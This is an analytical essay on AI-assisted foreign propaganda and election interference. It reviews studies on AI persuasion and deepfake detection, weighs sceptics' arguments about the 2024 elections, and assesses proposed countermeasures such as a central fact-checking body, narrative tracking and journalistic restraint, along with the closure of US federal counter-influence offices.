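In *Generative propaganda* (2025), published in the journal PNAS Nexus, Morgan Wack and colleagues, including Linvill, had a rare chance to compare a propaganda site's output before and after it adopted AI. The site, DCWeekly, had Russian ties, posed as an American news outlet and began using an OpenAI model to rewrite articles in September 2023. It then published more and covered a wider range of subjects, and survey participants found the AI-assisted articles about as persuasive as the earlier ones. The comparison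 cannot exclude other changes at the site in the same months, such as more money or staff. The survey also doesn't show whether the site could attract readers, because the researchers gave participants the articles to read.

Much larger experiments have tested persuasion through conversation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), later published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. Each participant rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, exchanged two to ten messages with a model that was trying to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the results with those of people who had no such conversation.

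Conversations moved opinion by 9.4 points on average, and the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions moved it by an estimated 15.9. A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinion 2.9 points, or 41%, more than a 200-word message by the same model, which implies that the message alone moved it by about 7 points. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

Personalisation added very little. The models could use the participant's initial opinion and reasons, and in some versions nine further facts such as age and party. This increased their effect by 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than one point. Telling a model to argue with information mattered much more, raising its effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. So fears about messages written for each voter look exaggerated, at least where everyone gets a capable arguer anyway. The result does not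 apply to choosing whom to contact, which Lilly's precinct example depended on.

When the researchers told one model to use invented information, it made more false claims but did not persuade more people. Even so, the most persuasive models and instructions tended to produce less accurate claims. When GPT-4o was told to argue with information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

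A follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), makes the comparison Lilly left open, between AI and the human writer it might replace. It tested AI against ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament and elite debaters, all of whom were paid. AI beat the ordinary people by 8.2 points and the debaters by 4.6. Its advantage came from volume. It averaged 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held AI to human length and speed, its lead over specially coached debaters disappeared. Russian trolls are not champion debaters, so AI might still argue better than they do in a short reply on X, but the large gains are in long exchanges.

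The Russian operations above mostly published videos, articles and posts. Participants in the experiments were paid, and according to the 2025 study's discussion, it is doubtful that many people would sit through a dense political argument with a machine in ordinary life.

### Were the effects on elections overestimated?

Felix Simon and Sacha Altay reviewed the 2024 elections in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They concluded that the predicted outsized effects of AI had not happened and that traditional sources of influence had mattered more. They argue that changing many minds is hard, that content has to reach the right people to have any effect, and that tailoring messages to individuals achieves little. The Alan Turing Institute likewise found no significant evidence that AI had altered election results.

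The sceptics still have the stronger argument about 2024. The cases Lilly relied on were a domestic robocall, a picture of unknown origin and a count that mixed foreign with domestic uses, while the Russian schemes that worried her most depended on money. Later research also confirms the sceptics' point about personalisation, and the inflated view counts of 2026 support their point about reach. The absence of a visible effect is weaker support than it sounds, though, because vote totals would not reveal a few hundred lost votes. The 2024 evidence is a good reason to reject claims of a very large AI effect, but it does not rule out a small one in a close race.

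Later evidence weakens their case about persuasion and distribution. Conversations with AI can shift political opinions by several points, and much of the shift lasts for a month, so persuasion looks less difficult once someone is willing to talk. Chatbots that repeat a new falsehood also bring it to people who never followed a Russian account, and hundreds of millions of people use chatbots every week. No observed Russian operation has yet combined the two by drawing large numbers of voters into long conversations with a persuasive model. The technology to do so is within reach, since the 2025 experiments trained a small model that can run on a laptop to be as persuasive as an earlier version of GPT-4o.

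## The countermeasures Lilly proposes

Lilly proposed most of her countermeasures in the September 2024 interview, in which Perry Carpenter asked what society should do once people can no longer tell real recordings from fakes. She did not rank her proposals or estimate their costs.

### Teaching people to pause

Lilly told 8th Layer Insights that people should "take a pause" when they come across a scandalous story. The delay gives them time to notice that no other outlet has reported it. Anyone who had waited a few hours before sharing the fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon would have seen the fire department's denial. In December 2024 she told The CyberWire that she hoped her novel would train readers to consider whether a foreign government is behind a post or an email.

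The advice works best against shocking stories. A notice that a polling station has moved across town, Lilly's own example, is too dull to give anyone a reason to pause.

Lilly was not very confident in education either. She said people had been calling for it since at least 2016 and "we're moving the ball very slowly". As a sign of progress, she cited cybersecurity advertisements shown during American football games, including the Super Bowl. These show that the subject has become prominent, but not that viewers have learned anything. She also said telling people how to process information raises free speech problems, especially in the United States. Some of her friends had fallen for the fake phishing emails in their own training, so expertise offers limited protection.

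### Spotting fakes by eye and by software

Lilly therefore wants detection technology alongside education. The transcript records her as saying the problem "can just be addressed" by raising awareness, but she calls for both in the previous sentence, so she almost certainly said "can't".

Carpenter did not name the 2023 study behind his claim that warned viewers find the deepfake about 20% of the time. His description closely fits an experiment by Lewis, Vu and colleagues, *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* (2023), in which about 1,100 people in Britain watched clips of Tom Cruise. Without any warning, one group watched five genuine clips and another watched four genuine clips and a high-quality deepfake. About a third of each group reported something out of the ordinary (34.1% and 32.9%), so the deepfake made no detectable difference.

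The researchers told a third group that at least one of the five clips was a deepfake and asked them to mark the fakes. In this group, 21.6% marked the deepfake and nothing else. Participants could mark as many clips as they liked, so this result is better than it sounds. Among those who marked just one, 39.3% chose correctly, about twice the rate expected from guessing.

False alarms were the bigger problem. About 45% of the warned viewers marked more than one clip as fake, and 78.4% wrongly marked at least one genuine video. Carpenter had remembered the second figure as about 20%.

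This result also matters for education. Participants who already knew about deepfakes were more likely to report something odd, but they were no better at identifying the fake. Teaching people only that deepfakes exist may make them doubt everything, which would increase the liar's dividend.

Detection software also raises false alarms. In a 2020 paper, Lewis and colleagues put the accuracy of leading detectors on internet videos at roughly 65%, though that figure is a poor guide to today's tools. A simple calculation still shows why automatic labelling is hard. Suppose a platform checks 10,000 videos, 100 of them fake, with a detector that is right 65% of the time on both real and fake videos. It catches 65 fakes and wrongly flags 3,465 genuine videos, so fewer than 2% of its warnings are correct. At 95% accuracy, it catches 95 fakes and wrongly flags 495 genuine videos, so about five in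 six warnings are still wrong. A detector is more useful when someone already has a reason to suspect a particular video.

The EU's analysts found that ordinary viewers could easily recognise many of the AI videos that foreign operators used in 2025. This was not a controlled test, and the sample may have missed the best fakes because nobody noticed them. The 2026 video about Sherrod Brown showed another limit of detection, because it attached invented claims to real photographs of a former intern. Software that looks for AI-generated images could correctly clear the photographs without catching the false claims.

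Lewis and colleagues concluded that the effect of a warning may depend on whether viewers trust whoever issues it, and that some viewers may dismiss warnings as politically biased. A November 2025 article in Tech Policy Press applies the same point to provenance systems, which attach a record of a file's origin to the file. Such a record is of little use to someone who distrusts the organisation that certified it.

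### A central fact-checking body

Lilly's most ambitious proposal is a "solid centralized fact checking organization", with a set method and a website that people know to visit. If another video of an explosion at the Pentagon appeared, they could check the site to see whether it was true.

Carpenter doubted that a polarised public would accept the new site's verdicts. He said people already call fact-checkers biased when they dislike the answer, even though good ones disclose their sources and acknowledge corrections. He thought anyone who relied on the site would be told they had been brainwashed.

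Lilly conceded much of this. She said that calling the body bipartisan might not be enough in the United States, "but I can't think of a better solution". She thought a United Nations version would be too slow and bureaucratic, and preferred one sponsored by the US government, or perhaps an American non-profit, to focus on narratives spreading inside the country. Carpenter later agreed that a central source would be a big help around elections.

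Her model was EUvsDisinfo (the transcript garbles the name), a website on which the EU's diplomatic service catalogues and rebuts pro-Kremlin disinformation. Lilly offered no evidence about how many Europeans consult it or whether it changes their minds. The task would also be harder for the American site she wants, which would have to rule on any shocking story, including ones that American politicians had started or repeated, whereas EUvsDisinfo answers a foreign government's claims.

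The Talarico case in October 2026 offers another argument for such a site, one Lilly did not make. Chatbots repeated the false accusation when they could find little else. A prompt correction from a well-known source might have given them something better to cite, and so reached people who would never visit a fact-checking site.

### What happened to the US offices

When Lilly made the proposal, several federal offices were already doing parts of this work. Within about a year, the government had closed or shrunk most of them.

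The State Department's Global Engagement Center, which exposed foreign propaganda, lost its funding in December 2024 when Congress failed to extend it. House Republicans and Elon Musk had accused it of censorship, according to Lawfare. Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed its successor in April 2025. ASIS International, an association for security professionals, reports that he presented the decision as a return to free speech principles.

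In February 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force. Her order, quoted by Michigan Public (2025), cited "more pressing priorities" and the risk of "further weaponization". Defense One (2025) reported that former officials compared the move to taking a "cop off the beat".

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps states protect elections, put its staff working on foreign disinformation on leave that same month, along with ten regional election advisers. It later cut more than 130 positions and removed web pages that debunked false claims about voting, according to Small Wars Journal (2025). Those pages were probably the closest federal equivalent to the site Lilly had in mind.

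Later in 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, shrank the Foreign Malign Influence Center and moved its functions elsewhere in the intelligence community. The Alliance for Securing Democracy, a research group, called the center the last federal body dedicated to tracking foreign states' interference.

Some work continued. Shortly before the 2026 midterms, Pentagon head Pete Hegseth told military cyber and intelligence agencies to prioritise election defence, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *Hegseth orders cyber, intelligence agencies to prioritize election defense*. But states and companies said they were getting less federal help, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Trump admin's retreat from foreign-influence fight is weakening US defenses, sources say*. In 2024, CISA ran an election war room to share intelligence with state and local officials, and briefed reporters every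 few hours. The day before the 2026 vote, the New York Times reported that the agency would be largely absent, as quoted in Political Wire's *CISA Retreats From Election Security Ahead of Midterms* (2026). President Trump's 2027 budget proposal would cut another $700 million from CISA, which could mean 900 more layoffs, according to Clark and Mannix (2026) in *This cybersecurity agency is supposed to protect U.S. elections*.

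These events damage the case for a government-backed body more than Carpenter's objection did. He expected part of the public to distrust a central fact-checker, but politicians who voiced the same distrust gained control of the existing offices and dismantled them. Early bipartisan support gave little protection. Issue One, a political reform group, pointed out that the Global Engagement Center once had the backing of both parties.

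Legal protection did not help much either. Just Security notes that the law authorising the Foreign Malign Influence Center forbids its formal closure before 2028, yet Gabbard could still strip it of most of its role. The body Lilly proposes would be a more obvious target because it would publicly declare stories true or false, whereas the center had never told citizens what to believe.

Lilly described part of the problem in December 2024, when she contrasted American policy, which tends to follow four-year terms, with Russian and Chinese plans that last for decades. A non-profit now looks like the more durable version of her idea because it would be harder for a new administration to close, though it would have to raise its own money.

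### Tracking narratives

When Carpenter brought up companies that sell narrative tracking, Lilly agreed that protecting a brand is one way to justify paying for it. For instance, a drinks company might want to know whether a rumour about contaminated bottles began with forty accounts created in the same week, and it can weigh the fee against lost sales. A county election office might need the same service, but it has no sales to justify the fee.

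Lilly said that think tanks have built similar platforms, but that nobody can monitor every narrative and account, and that funding is "always an issue". The EU's 2025 sample shows the limits of coverage, since it came mostly from X. A tracker could miss a false notice in a private neighbourhood group.

Narrative tracking has been most useful for connecting new fakes to known networks, as when Darren Linvill linked the Talarico video to Storm-1516. That link helped explain where the video came from, but it did not stop chatbots from repeating the accusation.

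Tracking also focuses on messages, but some of the most important evidence concerns money. An analyst could have noticed that Tenet Media's commentators repeated Russian talking points, but it took prosecutors to allege that RT was secretly funding the company. Commercial trackers therefore cannot make up for the closure of the FBI task force by collecting more posts.

Lilly also said researchers who anger powerful states need a support network so that they do not hide their findings out of fear.

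### Journalists and the Iranian leak

Lilly's strongest example of a successful defence is the response to Iran's hack-and-leak attempt in 2024. The Justice Department's *Three IRGC Cyber Actors Indicted for ‘Hack-and-Leak’ Operation* alleges that three employees of Iran's Revolutionary Guard Corps began breaking into the personal accounts of people connected with the Trump campaign around May. Between 27 June and 3 July they emailed stolen material to three people they believed were associated with Joe Biden's campaign, none of whom replied. From 22 July to the end of August they offered journalists files about possible vice-presidential candidates. The department's account does not report a trial of these allegations.

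Politico, the New York Times and the Washington Post received material, including the campaign's vetting report on JD Vance. They reported the apparent hack but withheld the details. Lilly said that they "realized it was from an Iranian state actor" and that journalists now work with the FBI to check their sources.

The newspapers gave no single reason for withholding the documents, according to ABC News' *News outlets were leaked insider material from the Trump campaign*. Politico said it did not know who its source, "Robert", was, and its editors thought the documents' origin was more newsworthy than their contents. The Post said it weighed authenticity, the source's motives and the public interest, and the Times would not discuss its reasons. Politico and the Post had both found two people to confirm that the documents were genuine. Authentication alone would therefore have favoured publication,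 but editorial judgement stopped it.

Jesse Eisinger of ProPublica disagreed with that judgement and thought the papers had "overlearned the lesson of 2016". He argued that once a document is known to be accurate, its news value matters more than its source, and that the vetting report might have revealed which of Vance's past statements worried the campaign most. He has a point, since withholding true information also affects what voters know. Kathleen Hall Jamieson, who wrote a book about the 2016 hacking, supported the papers because they could not be sure who was using them.

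Not every journalist showed this restraint. On 26 September, nine days after Lilly's interview appeared, the independent journalist Ken Klippenstein published the Vance dossier and told readers that Iran had reportedly obtained it by hacking. An FBI agent later visited his home to tell him he was the target of a foreign influence campaign, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Journalist who published leaked Vance dossier gets visit from FBI* (2024). One willing publisher is enough to make a file public, although large newspapers can still decide whether it dominates the news. In 2016 WikiLeaks released the stolen Democratic emails in bulk, which put more pressure on newspapers to cover them.

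Lilly's transcript says such operations are "always likely to be successful", which contradicts the point she had just made. She probably said "less likely".

AI makes the authentication step more valuable. The Russian operators behind Dark Clark used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents. Reporters who check with people who have access to the originals have a good chance of exposing such forgeries, however convincing.

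### Wilde's institutional alternative

Gavin Wilde, who worked on Russia and election security at the National Security Council, discussed Lilly's book with her in 2022. In August 2024 he also welcomed the newspapers' restraint. In *The Misguided Emphasis on U.S. Political Campaign Hacks*, Wilde (2024) argued that foreign hackers count on Americans to exploit a leak for their own purposes, so refusing to do so can deter them.

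He also distinguished the voting system from public debate. Officials can map voting systems, detect faults and keep paper ballots as a backup, but nobody can do the same for political argument or reliably tell foreign influence from domestic politics. He thinks resilience is a better strategy for public debate than trying to prevent all interference.

In *Rethinking Deepfake Response with Gavin Wilde* (2025), Sherman, Wilde and Patja place deepfakes in the long history of audiovisual fakery. Wilde (2025), in *Pyrite or Panic?*, accepts that deepfakes have become easier to make and harder to distinguish from genuine recordings, but he favours institutional safeguards over digital ones. In court, for example, a lawyer who wants to use a recording generally has to offer evidence that it is what the lawyer claims, and the other side can challenge it, so the jury does not have to rely on its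 eyesight.

Lilly is closer to Wilde than her interest in detection software suggests, since a fact-checking body and careful newsrooms are both institutions. His distinction also points to a more workable version of her plan, in which an official site covers only voting procedures. Such a site would be easier to defend than one that judged shocking stories in general. A county election office can say where a polling place is because it runs the polling place. No government office has comparable authority to say whether a candidate assaulted someone years ago, and many voters would see its verdict as partisan.

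Wilde's approach avoids the technical arms race by relying on institutions instead of software but, like Lilly's, it is vulnerable to political change. In 2024 he called the cooperation between federal, state and local election officials "laudable, effective, and continuous", but much of the federal contribution has since gone.

### Governments, platforms and AI developers

The recommendations in *Russian Information Warfare* (2022) predate ChatGPT. According to its publisher, Lilly uses her cases to work out when Russia uses particular cyber operations, which parts of an election it attacks and why, and then suggests improvements to US policy. Her comparison of the United States and France shows how this is useful. If hackers mainly steal from campaigns and leave critical election infrastructure alone, campaign email deserves more protection. But better email security doesn't stop fabricated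 videos, because making them doesn't require stealing anything.

Lilly says little about what platforms or AI developers should do. In December 2024 she called the online information space an "unregulated wild west environment" but did not propose any regulation. In September she welcomed friends' efforts to correct language models' biases about gender, ethnicity and education, but that is a separate problem from foreign influence.

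This is a large omission, because companies have since taken some of the most direct action. OpenAI banned the accounts behind Dark Clark, and X suspended the account that posted the Talarico video. Only Google and Microsoft can change how their chatbots handle a new accusation with almost no reliable reporting behind it.
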